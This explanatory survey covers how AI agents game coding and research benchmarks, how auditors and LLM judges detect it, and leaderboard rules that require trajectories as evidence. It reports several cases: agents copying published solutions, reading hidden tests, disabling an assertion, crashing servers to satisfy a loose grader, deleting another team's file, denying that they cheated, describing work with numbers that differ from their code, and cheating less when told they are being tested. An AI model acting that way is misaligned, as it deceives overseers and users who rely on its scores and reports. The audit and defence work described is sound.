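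Another AutoLab audit examined a task in which the agent had to train a very small neural network to judge positions in a board game. The container held the correct labels for the test positions, so a program could have returned those labels and scored perfectly. Nothing in the saved run showed that the agent's program did so, and Shao and colleagues recorded only the exposure, without accusing the agent of gaming.

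The judge can also dismiss the filter's reason for flagging a run but find gaming elsewhere in it. In a SWE-Bench Pro run on Ansible, a tool for managing servers, the filter flagged the agent for reading an environment variable. The judge dismissed this because it happened in a test script the agent had written. But the container held the finished fix and the hidden tests, and the agent had read both, compared its files with the official ones, and submitted the official patch.

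### How accurate the judge was

To test HackDetect, people labelled 53 trajectories from Frontier Science, OpenAI's benchmark of scientific research tasks. The usual shortcut on this benchmark is to find the paper behind a task and copy its solution.

| Label given by people | Judge: misleading | Judge: not misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the source paper | 29 | 9 |
| Genuinely derived | 2 | 10 |
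| Remembered, without using tools | 0 | 3 |

The judge flagged 31 runs and was right about 29, a precision of 0.94. It found 29 of the 38 copied solutions, a recall of 0.76. Because it missed about a quarter of the copying, the counts for Frontier Science are probably too low. Shao and colleagues treat the three remembered answers as outside the method's scope, so even a perfect HackDetect score would leave contamination from training uncounted.

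The judge's precision was high partly because copying was common in the sample. It wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine derivations, or about 17%. If it made errors at the same rates on a benchmark where agents gamed only 50 of 1,000 runs, it would catch 38 of the 50 but also flag about 158 honest runs. Roughly four in five flags would then be wrong.

Twelve runs are far too few to estimate that error rate reliably, and the evidence from other benchmarks is more encouraging. HackDetect matched all 21 human labels on a sample from MLS-Bench, including runs where the agent read a held-out file but didn't use it. It also flagged none of 820 runs from five other sets, which would be very unlikely if it typically wrongly flagged one honest agent in six.

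### What 2,385 trajectories showed

The full audit covered 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Runs audited | Runs with a finding | How the auditors chose or counted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science | 494 | 331 (67.0%) | Passing runs only |
| AutoLab | 36 | 24 (66.7%) | One run per task, exposures counted |
| SWE-bench Verified | 106 | 23 (21.7%) | Preselected as suspicious |
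| SWE-Bench Pro | 130 | 14 (10.8%) | Preselected as suspicious |
| FrontierSWE | 42 | 4 (9.5%) | |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 85 | 8 (9.4%) | Preselected as suspicious |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 104 | 9 (8.7%) | |
| Terminal-Bench | 52 | 4 (7.7%) | Preselected as suspicious |
| WildClawBench | 105 | 6 (5.7%) | Preselected as suspicious |
| DeepSWE | 111 | 5 (4.5%) | |
| Internal web-research benchmark | 300 | 3 (1.0%) | |
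| MLS-Bench Lite | 139 | 0 | |
| Four other internal sets | 681 | 0 | |

The rates in the five preselected rows do not measure how common gaming is across all runs. The 21.7% for SWE-bench Verified means that auditors confirmed gaming in 23 of 106 suspicious runs. Estimating the share of all runs that were gamed would also require knowing how many runs the auditors passed over.

The top two rows measure different things, though they look almost identical. On Frontier Science, the audit found that agents received credit for answers they had mostly copied. On AutoLab, it found tasks that had a shortcut, but the agent did some of them honestly, including the hash join and the radix sort. AutoLab's 66.7% therefore describes how the benchmark was built and should not appear in a list of cheating rates.

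The 67.0% figure for Frontier Science is a share of the 494 attempts that passed, out of 960 made by GPT-5.5 and Kimi-k2.6 (480 each). As a share of all 960 attempts, it is 34.5%. The 67.0% figure is the useful one for somebody reading a leaderboard, because it describes the passes that make up the score.

The two models had similar rates, 65.0% of passes for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi-k2.6, with overlapping margins of error. That points to the benchmark rather than to a habit of one model. (GPT-5.5 was also the default judge, so it may have been judging its own runs. If it was lenient with itself, the effect was too small to separate from noise.)

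More than three quarters of the findings come from Frontier Science, so the 18% average across the whole table is misleading.

The clean sets also call for some caution. All except MLS-Bench Lite are internal, and some of the researchers work at Tencent, whose Hunyuan team took part in the study. The internal sets may be clean simply because private tasks have no published solutions to copy, but outsiders cannot check. Shao and colleagues constructed exploits on MLS-Bench, which shows that shortcuts were possible there, so its clean audit reflects how the agents behaved as much as it reflects the benchmark itself.

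### Five measured inflation values

HackDetect's judge decides whether a score is misleading, not by how much. Shao and colleagues calculated the inflation separately, for the five cases with a usable comparison score:

| Case | Inflation (G) | Source of the comparison score |
|---|---|---|
| Empty submission on WildClawBench | 1.00 | Scoring it again after checking that the submission was valid |
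| Loophole in EdgeBench's evaluation code | 0.859 | Paired scores published by EdgeBench's designers |
| Feedback from EdgeBench's grader | 0.835 | Paired scores published by EdgeBench's designers |
| Column order in MLS-Bench's causal task | 0.621 | The same task without the revealing order |
| Copied papers on Frontier Science | 0.447 | Runs on the same tasks that did not use the source paper |

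EdgeBench, a separate benchmark, reports gaming found during its development. In one example, the grader's feedback told the agent how far off it was on each test case, and the agent used those errors over more than 400 submissions to reconstruct the hidden targets.

The first four comparisons are fairly clean, since each compares a score with a known flaw to a score without it. The Frontier Science value of 0.447 is weaker. It is the difference between the average for runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the average for the rest (0.403). Shao and colleagues describe this as the effect of removing access to the answer, but the two averages seem to come from sorting existing runs, not from rerunning the agents with the paper blocked.

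Sorting runs this way can exaggerate the gap for two reasons. The paper contains the right answer, so a correct derivation will also resemble it, and the close matches will include good work as well as copied work. Agents that failed to find the paper may also have been less persistent in general. A rerun with the paper blocked would settle how much of the gap comes from copying, and results from SWE-Bench Pro suggest that agents would legitimately earn back some of the lost credit.

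Four of the five values come from individual cases or subsets where a comparison happened to exist, and the fifth, the causal case, comes from one of the constructed exploits. They show that inflation can be very large, but none is a benchmark average, so a reader can't multiply them by the audit's rates to correct a leaderboard.

### CAISI's audit of its own logs

The audit that Hamin and Edelman describe took place at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models. CAISI built an LLM-based tool to search evaluation logs it had collected for other purposes. It improved the tool over several rounds, and people confirmed every successful case before counting it.

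The results fall into CAISI's two categories, solution contamination (the agent obtains the answer) and grader gaming (it exploits the scoring):

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Category | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
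| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks or wrote code to suit the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These are lower bounds because the tool may have missed cases. They also average over models that behaved very differently. The SWE-bench Verified results cover five models with one attempt each at 498 tasks, or 2,490 logs. CAISI found five cases of grader gaming, all from o4-mini. So the rate was 0.2% overall, 1% for o4-mini, and zero for the other four.

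In one of the five, a bug caused an assertion to fail. An assertion is a line that stops a program when something is wrong. The issue suggested removing duplicate values, but o4-mini instead turned the assertion into a comment, which disabled the check and left the duplicates in place.

The higher rate on CVE-Bench comes from tasks that define success loosely. In some of them, an agent is supposed to take a server offline by exploiting a particular software flaw, but the grader checks only whether the server has stopped responding. GPT-4o kept sending random data to one such server until it failed. Several models found the same loopholes in the same tasks, so fixing a few tasks would probably remove much of the 4.8%.

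Failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI checked for flag guessing tried it on at least one Cybench task, some of them in a majority of attempts, but no guess worked. Agents on SWE-bench Verified edited the test files, which the harness restores before grading. An audit of these logs would therefore report much more gaming if it counted attempts rather than successes.

### Why published rates differ so much

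| Source | What it counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | Passes won by cheating | All logs | At least 0.3% |
| Meerkat, Cybench | Runs with cheating | Successful runs | 3.4% |
| Dreadnode, Cybench challenges | Passes involving cheating | Passes | 37.1% |
| Shao and colleagues, Frontier Science | Passes with misleading scores | Passes | 67.0% |

The first three rows concern the same benchmark, yet the highest figure is more than a hundred times the lowest. Kouremetis and colleagues present this gap as evidence that earlier audits badly underestimated the problem. They may be partly right, but some of the gap comes from the choice of denominator. Under their baseline prompt, passes that involved cheating make up 37.1% of all passes but only 15.4% of all runs.

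Definitions matter at least as much. Dreadnode counted any search that named the challenge, whereas CAISI counted a Cybench run only if the agent solved the challenge using what it found. The models also differ. CAISI's logs include many older models, and it caught only GPT-5 (three times) and o3 (once) solving Cybench challenges this way. Those two were the more recent and capable models it tested. An older model might have been just as likely to look for a write-up but less able to find one.

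Some kinds of cheating are possible only with network access. CAISI left the internet on for SWE-bench Verified so that agents could install software, and o3 used it to read the repaired code on GitHub. What an agent can find online also depends on the type of task. A research problem taken from a paper has a complete solution online, while a private task may have none.

Zhang (2026) and the research group Transluce studied 8,600 real coding sessions for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. They found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of sessions and evading oversight in about another 2%. In one session, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. These sessions had no leaderboard and usually no hidden grader, so the rates don't estimate how common benchmark gaming is. They are more useful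 as evidence that the behaviour also occurs outside tests.

Before comparing two gaming rates, a reader needs to know whether each counts attempts or successes, whether it is a share of all runs or only of passing runs, and what the agents could access. Without those details, even a tenfold difference may mean little.

### What an LLM judge misses

Long trajectories are the hardest for a judge to assess. An agent can work honestly for hours yet copy the fix with a single command. Giving the judge the whole record is expensive, may exceed what the model can read at once, and makes the one line that matters easy to miss. HackDetect avoids this by showing the judge only selected events, but detection then depends on the filter. If the filter misses the decisive command, nothing prompts the judge to look for it.

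The alternative is to read everything in small pieces. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that carry out research. Its judge reads five steps at a time and must quote the record for every observation, and a program discards any quotation that doesn't match exactly. This stops the judge from inventing evidence, although it can still misread a real passage.

Reading in pieces creates a problem of its own, because small error rates add up. A run of 2,000 steps has 400 pieces of five steps. If a judge wrongly flagged just 1% of innocent pieces, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an honest run would be

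1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.98

so nearly every long run would look guilty. A second look at each flag is essential. *Open-Endedness Bench* puts its questions about rule-breaking to the judge three times and takes the majority. If each vote were wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But three votes from one model are not independent, since whatever misled it once may well mislead it again.

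On PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents train language models, the method's judge flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the benchmark's own auditors had identified as cheating. This is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. The result also covers only cheating runs, so it doesn't show how often the judge would flag an honest one.

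How well an LLM judge detects cheating depends heavily on how clear the cheating is. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) set up programming problems in which agents could easily hardcode the test cases or edit the test files. They compared an LLM judge with human review and found the judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. This finding may not apply to subtler exploits, such as the bandit program that guessed its seed, which are much more ambiguous than an overwritten test file.

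Shao and colleagues rated exposures by how hard they are to detect. By their estimate, the most common kind, a public answer, is also the easiest to detect, and they conclude that exposures that are harder to detect are rarer. They may be right, but a method that finds easy cases best would produce the same pattern even if subtle cases were common.

An agent's written reasoning can help reveal gaming. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the AI risk research institute MIRI, cites Kunvar Thaman's finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. A judge that relied only on these rationales would have no evidence in the other 28%.

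Agents' accounts of their own work are much less reliable than their trajectories. The UK's AI Security Institute asked the five models that had cheated on its security tasks whether they had done so, and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

An agent's explanations can also mislead human reviewers. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on HoneyBench, a set of tasks that tempt agents to cheat. When the automated grader flagged some runs, peralice skimmed them and suspected a bug in the grader because the model's explanations looked honest. A closer reading showed that the grader was right and that the model had described its solutions using numbers that differed from those in its code. Before overruling a grader, auditors should check the submitted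 files rather than rely on the agent's summary of them.

### Whether the newest models cheat less

In early December 2026, several outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less (e.g. Cawley, 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward hacking test measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the tasks private so that they stay out of training data.

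Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
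| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, but the margins of error are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so differences of two or three points near the top may be noise. The gap between those models and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be noise.

Most of this compares companies rather than model generations. The clearest evidence of change over time is the drop from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Google's newer models also did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but that comparison is weaker because Flash may not be the direct predecessor of either Gemini 4 model in the table. Improvement in two developers' models would be real progress, but it would not show that cheating is falling everywhere, and several models on the list still cheat in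 a large share of runs.

Gray Swan's definition also covers more than benchmark gaming. It includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, which doesn't inflate a benchmark score. The 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore doesn't mean that 99.2% of its passes elsewhere are sound. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

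A low rate could also mean that a model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. To check for this, peralice took one task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a line to the prompt telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The newer model cheated less even without the line, so recognising tests doesn't fully explain the improvement. But if it often recognises tests without being told, any test of cheating will understate how often it cheats.

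This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But in the wider HoneyBench results, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, while Gray Swan reports 4.1% for both models. For comparison, peralice also ran a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task that has a known grading flaw but was not built as a trap, and Fable 5.2 exploited the flaw.

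## Rules that make a score conditional on evidence

A leaderboard can refuse to count a pass until the submitter supplies evidence of how the agent achieved it. Terminal-Bench adopted such rules in 2026, after several submissions turned out to have scores that weren't fairly comparable with the rest.

### Four submissions to Terminal-Bench

In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted an agent, OB-1, that seemed to have earned first place. Most tasks had a five-minute limit, but OpenBlock had set every limit to 30 minutes. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), this gave the agent more time on 75 tasks, the usual time on two and less time on three. OpenBlock said it had not known that changing the limits was cheating. The maintainers believed the company had acted in good faith and replaced the score with a footnote. OpenBlock soon resubmitted with the correct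 limits, and OB-1 returned to first place.

Terminal-Bench's 2026 integrity update lists that case and three others. In one of them, OB-1's program file contained encrypted solutions. The maintainers removed the agent from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologized publicly.

QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's folder of tests during setup. QuantFlow said this step was accidentally left over from adapting the code for its own automated testing. The maintainers removed Pilot but invited QuantFlow to resubmit. The explanation is plausible, but an agent that has the tests can score well without being able to do the tasks, even if its developer included them by accident.

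ForgeCode's agent starts by writing an instruction file for itself called `AGENTS.md`. In several runs, the agent downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file. The maintainers changed the scores of those runs to zero.

### What the rules require

The update distinguishes reward hacking by the model from cheating, in which the submitter alters the benchmark to the agent's advantage or gives the agent information about particular tasks. It sets these rules:

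- Submitters must supply a trajectory for every passing run.
- A judge model reads every pass, and a run with reward hacking scores zero.
- If a submitter cheated, the maintainers take down the submission at once and decide case by case whether the company may submit again.
- Submitters can challenge the judge's findings.

ForgeCode's case falls between the two definitions. The maintainers listed it as cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking. ForgeCode had designed the step that wrote the file, while the agent found the answers during the run.

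The maintainers also promised to publish the judge so that submitters could check their results before uploading them. This is fair to honest developers, who may not know that their agent has found a shortcut, but a dishonest developer could use the judge to adjust an agent until the judge no longer flagged it.

Requiring trajectories only for passes makes sense for catching inflated scores, but it does not help anyone find runs that the grader wrongly failed. Dong and colleagues want benchmarks to release the actions, tool results, screenshots and state changes from their runs alongside the scores. They also want each failure attributed to the task, the evidence, the grader or the agent.

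### How the rules operate now

Harbor is the software that runs Terminal-Bench, and its website, Harbor Hub, stores the results. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* describes the procedure for version 2.1:

1. The submitter uploads complete results, with at least five runs of each task.
2. Automatic checks confirm that the task versions are right, that nobody has changed the time or resource limits, and that passing runs have trajectories where the leaderboard requires them.
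3. A language model analyses the trajectories.
4. The leaderboard's administrators review the submission and decide whether to publish it.

The automatic checks target the mistake OpenBlock made with its time limits. Once a submission passes, Harbor publishes the runs, which the submitter generally can't edit or delete. Corrections require a new upload. The guide has no instructions for challenging a finding.

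These details apply to only one version. In *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, Shaw (2026) sends submitters to a GitHub repository instead and advises developers to cite the exact version with any score. By late November the benchmark had reached version 4.1.0, and its current instructions still show five runs per task. Uploads are private by default, so a score quoted in an announcement may not have gone through the leaderboard's review.

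The maintainers have also changed Terminal-Bench so that less depends on the judge. Since version 3.0, Harbor has copied an agent's finished work into a separate container for grading, which blocks many ways of tampering with the tests and keeps the output for later re-grading. The maintainers also tell agents not to look online for solutions. They call this "surprisingly effective" but give no figures.

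Saved output also makes corrections easier. Under the numbering that Terminal-Bench introduced with version 4.0, a change in the second number means old output must be regraded, and a change in the third means old results still count.

### A reporting gate

Terminal-Bench's rules include some of the checks from earlier sections. A complete gate would require a score to clear five steps before anyone reported it as verified:

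1. **Source check.** The designers establish where the tasks and answers came from and whether an agent could reach a copy. They repair or drop any task that leaks.
2. **Complete record.** The evaluator saves every run, including failures and crashes, with its environment, settings, trajectory and output.
3. **Re-grade.** Someone runs the grader again on the saved output and investigates any pass that fails.
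4. **Answer trace.** A reviewer confirms that the credited answer came from work the agent did during the run.
5. **Repeat runs.** The evaluator runs the agent again and reports how often it passes.

The order of the steps mainly saves money and effort. Finding a leak at the first step avoids paying for a spoiled run, and repeat runs come last because they cost the most. A pass has to clear every step, so the order does not affect which passes are accepted, but it does change how many each step appears to remove.

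Sediqin and colleagues tested something close to the last three steps with their Trust Layer, which also checks the agent's report of its work. They present the re-grade and the repeats together because both follow fixed rules, while the other two checks rely partly on an LLM judge.

| Passes remaining | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 84 | 180 |
| After the re-grade | 50 | 156 |
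| After the re-grade and repeats | 34 | 90 |
| After all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

Most of the rejections don't depend on an LLM judge. The two deterministic checks account for 50 of the 65 rejected passes on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of the 104 on Terminal-Bench. Adding three newer models on Agents' Last Exam barely changed the result, with 29 of 133 passes surviving.

The order of the checks greatly affects how many passes each one rejects here. The answer trace alone rejects 31 of the 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam. When it and the check on the agent's report are applied after the re-grade and the repeats, the two together reject only 15 more, because the earlier checks have already removed many of the passes the answer trace would have caught.

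A rejected pass may still be honest. An agent that honestly solved a Terminal-Bench task in four of five runs would lose the pass. The 42.2% is the share of passes that cleared all four checks, a much stricter standard than earning the credit once.

### Why the counts do not rank the models

It is tempting to turn the surviving passes into a new leaderboard. On Agents' Last Exam, they came out as follows:

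| Model | Recorded passes | Cleared all four | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 8 | 40.0% | 21.9% to 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 4 | 26.7% | 10.9% to 52.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 18 | 4 | 22.2% | 9.0% to 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 | 2 | 11.1% | 3.1% to 32.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 13 | 1 | 7.7% | 1.4% to 33.3% |

Each model had at most 20 recorded passes, so even the intervals for the top and bottom models overlap. Sediqin and colleagues therefore decline to rank the models, but they conclude that most of every model's recorded passes fail at least one check.

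Even with more data, each share would still be a fraction of the model's own recorded passes, so a model that reliably solved only two easy tasks would score 100%. Some rejections also come from missing evidence. Of the 34 passes that failed the re-grade, 23 had results that contradicted the recorded score, and the software could not check the other 11 offline. Of the 31 that failed the answer trace, 22 counted as gamed and nine had no verdict. How many passes a model loses to missing evidence depends partly on which tasks it passed.

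On Terminal-Bench, some of the intervals do not overlap. Claude Opus 5.5 kept 27 of its 47 passes (43% to 71%), while GPT-5.6 Sol kept 2 of 19 (3% to 31%). The difference is probably real, but each leaderboard submission used its own harness and settings, so the model may explain only part of it.

### Zero, exclude or report a range

Leaderboard operators must decide how to treat a pass that the evidence does not support. They can score it as zero, leave it out of the calculation, or report a range of possible scores. The best choice depends on whether the evidence contradicts the pass or is simply missing, and a single "failed the check" label does not distinguish the two cases.

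Gao and Zhou (2026), in *Can Agent Benchmarks Support Their Scores?*, build their method on this distinction. They write a checklist for each task from the benchmark's own definition of success and compare it with the files saved from the run. A run gets one of three labels: the evidence supports success, the evidence contradicts it, or nobody can tell. If P runs out of N have support and U are unknown, the score must lie between

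P / N and (P + U) / N

The lower bound treats every unknown run as a failure and the upper bound treats every one as a success.

To see how the three treatments differ, suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and the benchmark records 60 passes. On review, the evidence supports 42 of the passes, contradicts eight, and is missing for the other ten. The evidence confirms all 40 failures.

| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
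|---|---|---|
| Recorded score | 60/100 | 60% |
| Score unsupported passes as zero | 42/100 | 42% |
| Exclude unsupported passes | 42/82 | 51% |
| Report a range | 42/100 to 52/100 | 42% to 52% |

Now suppose the submitter also loses the records of 20 failed runs, and the leaderboard excludes those as well. The score becomes 42/62, or 68%, which is higher than the original 60%, so exclusion rewards missing records. If the excluded runs count as zeros instead, the score stays at 42%. The range widens to between 42% and 72%, so readers can at least see that something is wrong.

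Gao and Zhou applied their method to five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Recorded score | Supported range | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | Phone apps | 61.0% | 15.9% to 65.9% | 50.0% |
| AgentDojo | Office-style tasks with security attacks | 80.7% | 63.7% to 80.3% | 16.7% |
| τ³-bench, retail | Customer service | 77.0% | 70.7% to 71.0% | 0.3% |
| AppWorld | Apps used through code | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0% |
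| MiniWoB | Small web pages | 40.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |

AndroidWorld's range is wide because the saved files often lacked the phone's final state. The percentages fit 82 runs, with 13 confirmed successes, 28 confirmed failures and 41 that nobody could decide. Saving the final state would narrow the range, whereas running more tasks would only reduce sampling error. The retail benchmark's records are almost complete, but they contradict the grader in 24 cases, so the recorded score is about six points above the top of its range.

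A narrow range does not show that the agent earned its score. *AppWorld*'s files show that the required changes took place, but an agent that copied the answers could have made the same changes. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) distinguishes evidence that a result occurred from evidence of what the agent relied on to get it. *AgentEval* (2026), a later framework for assessing agents, treats the three labels and the bounds as established tools to use alongside other checks.

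Scoring a pass as zero is sensible when the evidence contradicts it, provided readers understand that the zero is a penalty, not an estimate of ability. In Cursor's test on SWE-Bench Pro, scoring every retrieved fix as zero would have left Claude Opus 4.8 Max at about 32%, far below the 73.0% it scored when access to the fixes was blocked. Where a rerun is practical, it gives a much better estimate of ability.

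Evaluators can better handle runs with missing evidence by reporting a range of scores or, as Terminal-Bench does, refusing a submission until it includes the trajectories. Excluding runs is fair when the evaluator's own equipment failed, as long as the number excluded appears beside the score.

### The case for compulsory audit trails

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) would make disclosure a condition of publishing any ranking, under the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees a model score 70% on SWE-bench Verified in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around it. The director has no way of knowing that the model may have seen some of the tasks in training, or that the tests required details the tasks never mentioned.

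Ganhotra's trail would accompany the score and include the results of manual reviews, the hidden requirements in the tests, the steps taken against leaks and the remaining uncertainty. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, readers would also get a separate score for that part. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro fall short of this standard because OpenAI published its findings without the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone.

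The same norm would cover companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 had scored 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but disclosed nothing about how it had composed or vetted the test. Cursor likewise promoted a model with scores on its own CursorBench. Ganhotra objects that nobody outside these companies can check the numbers.

This trail mostly documents the benchmark, whereas Terminal-Bench's rules document the run. A leaderboard needs both, because a thorough review of the tasks would not have revealed the solutions stored in OB-1, and a full set of trajectories would not show that a test requires a function name the task never states.

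CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives practical reasons for sharing transcripts, its word for trajectories. The SWE-bench repository hosts the logs of leaderboard submissions, so when people discovered the leak in the repositories' history, they could assess its effect on existing scores. CAISI also learned from other evaluators' transcripts that they had run SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI had allowed it. The benchmark's documentation had not specified either setup.

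*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of what an evaluator can publish. It tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database, with eight attempts at each. LLM reviewers read all 2,912 runs, and people checked every finding before it counted.

Cole and colleagues found attempts to exploit the task or the grader in 38 runs (1.3%). GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, searched for the private seeds behind the hidden test cases but did not find them. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Eight of the 38 runs had earned some credit, so they set those scores to zero, which lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. They released the original scores with the audit data, so anyone who disagrees with a decision can reverse it. Restoring all eight scores would leave the ranking unchanged.

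That rate is low partly because, before accepting a task, the designers had agents try to maximize their scores without doing the work, sometimes with access to the grading code. The result also shows that an audit can help the evaluator, since it gives readers evidence that gaming hardly affected these scores.

### Cost

Requiring five runs of every task, a judge for every pass and a human review puts a heavy burden on a small developer. Terminal-Bench lists costs of roughly $200 to $600 for many entries on its version 2.1 leaderboard, but longer tasks cost far more. On OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra averaged $234.63 per attempt, so eight attempts at all 26 tasks cost about $48,800, not counting hardware. The same number of attempts with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about $285.

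Almost all of that money goes on running the agent. Saving the record and re-grading the output add little to the cost, so a leaderboard can reasonably require both of everyone. It could then ask for extra repeats only where they matter, such as when a submission claims first place by a small margin. Dropping repeats altogether would not be worth the savings, since on Terminal-Bench they removed 66 of the 156 passes that had survived the re-grade.

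OpenAI, Anthropic and several other organizations fund Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard runs. This helps with the cost, but it also means that companies are helping pay for a ranking that includes their own models, which is another reason to keep the records public.

### Trade secrets

A trajectory can reveal the prompts, tools and working methods that a company has spent months developing. CAISI suggests two alternatives to full publication. The evaluator can release transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, which also keeps the rest of the test private. If it can't do that, it can publish the configuration and explain how it reviewed the transcripts.

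A subset is useful only if the submitter doesn't choose it. Suppose a maintainer picks 20 passes at random after the runs have finished. If the submitter planted answers for half of the tasks, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about one in a million. But if the agent gamed only 5% of its passes, the sample would miss them all 36% of the time. Sampling is therefore much better at catching widespread cheating than occasional reward hacking, which it can easily miss.

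Readers who see only the review method have to trust the submitter, and OpenBlock was able to hide solutions in its agent's program because the program was secret. A company with a real need for secrecy could show the full record to the maintainers in confidence. If it refuses, a leaderboard can still list the score but should mark it as unverified.

### Leaking answers through published trajectories

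The trajectory of an honest pass contains a working solution, so a rule meant to expose contamination may cause more of it.

The risk of exposing solutions by publishing trajectories depends on the benchmark. The fixes for SWE-bench tasks were already public, so published trajectories add little exposure. For tasks that experts wrote from scratch, the trajectories could be the first public solutions.

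Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* describes how the Terminal-Bench site marks its data with a canary string, a unique piece of text that developers can use to recognize the data and keep it out of training, though nothing forces them to do so. The maintainers also remove tasks that have been compromised. Version 4.0 dropped two because their solutions had become public.

OWE-Bench has a stronger defense during the test. Its agents search a copy of the web saved on October 1, 2026, before the trajectories came out, so no agent can look them up. Models trained later may still have seen the trajectories. The best remaining option is for a leaderboard to give reviewers the trajectories immediately and publish them when it retires the tasks. Outsiders would have to wait to check the scores, which is a real drawback, but a smaller one than never being able to check them.

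### Wrongful accusation

A judge that reads every passing run will sometimes be wrong, and a public finding of cheating can damage a company. Harbor's *rewardhackbench* tests judges on 1,000 Terminal-Bench runs labeled for cheating and reward hacking. The recommended judge, GPT-5.4 mini in the Codex harness, never wrongly reported cheating by a submitter. It wrongly reported reward hacking in 2 of 158 runs and missed it in 4 of 370.

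Those are excellent results, but small error rates matter when the judge reads hundreds of runs. An honest agent that attempted 89 tasks five times each and passed 80% of the 445 runs would have 356 passes. At a rate of 2 in 158, the judge would wrongly flag four or five of them, lowering the agent's score by about one point. That could be enough to lose a place on the version 2.1 leaderboard. The estimated rate is based on only two errors, so the true rate could be several times higher or lower. Most of the test runs also come from DebugML's collection of cheating cases, which may be easier to judge than new ones.

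Submitters therefore need the right to challenge a finding. Appeals work best when the submitter receives the exact passage that led to the flag and a person decides the outcome. OWE-Bench's evaluators go further and have people check each finding before it affects a score.

Clear rules also reduce false accusations. CAISI had told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up any additional details of a vulnerability, although it considered downloading the program's source code reasonable. It rewrote the prompt to allow the source code, forbid published exploits, and state that crashing the server some other way would count as a failure. With the improved prompts, its review tool produced fewer false alarms.

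Leaderboards should also keep the score separate from any judgment about motive. Setting a run to zero requires evidence that the agent took a shortcut, but that isn't enough to call a company dishonest without evidence of what its staff knew. In 2025, Terminal-Bench's maintainers took down OB-1's score because of the time limits but said they believed OpenBlock had made an honest mistake.
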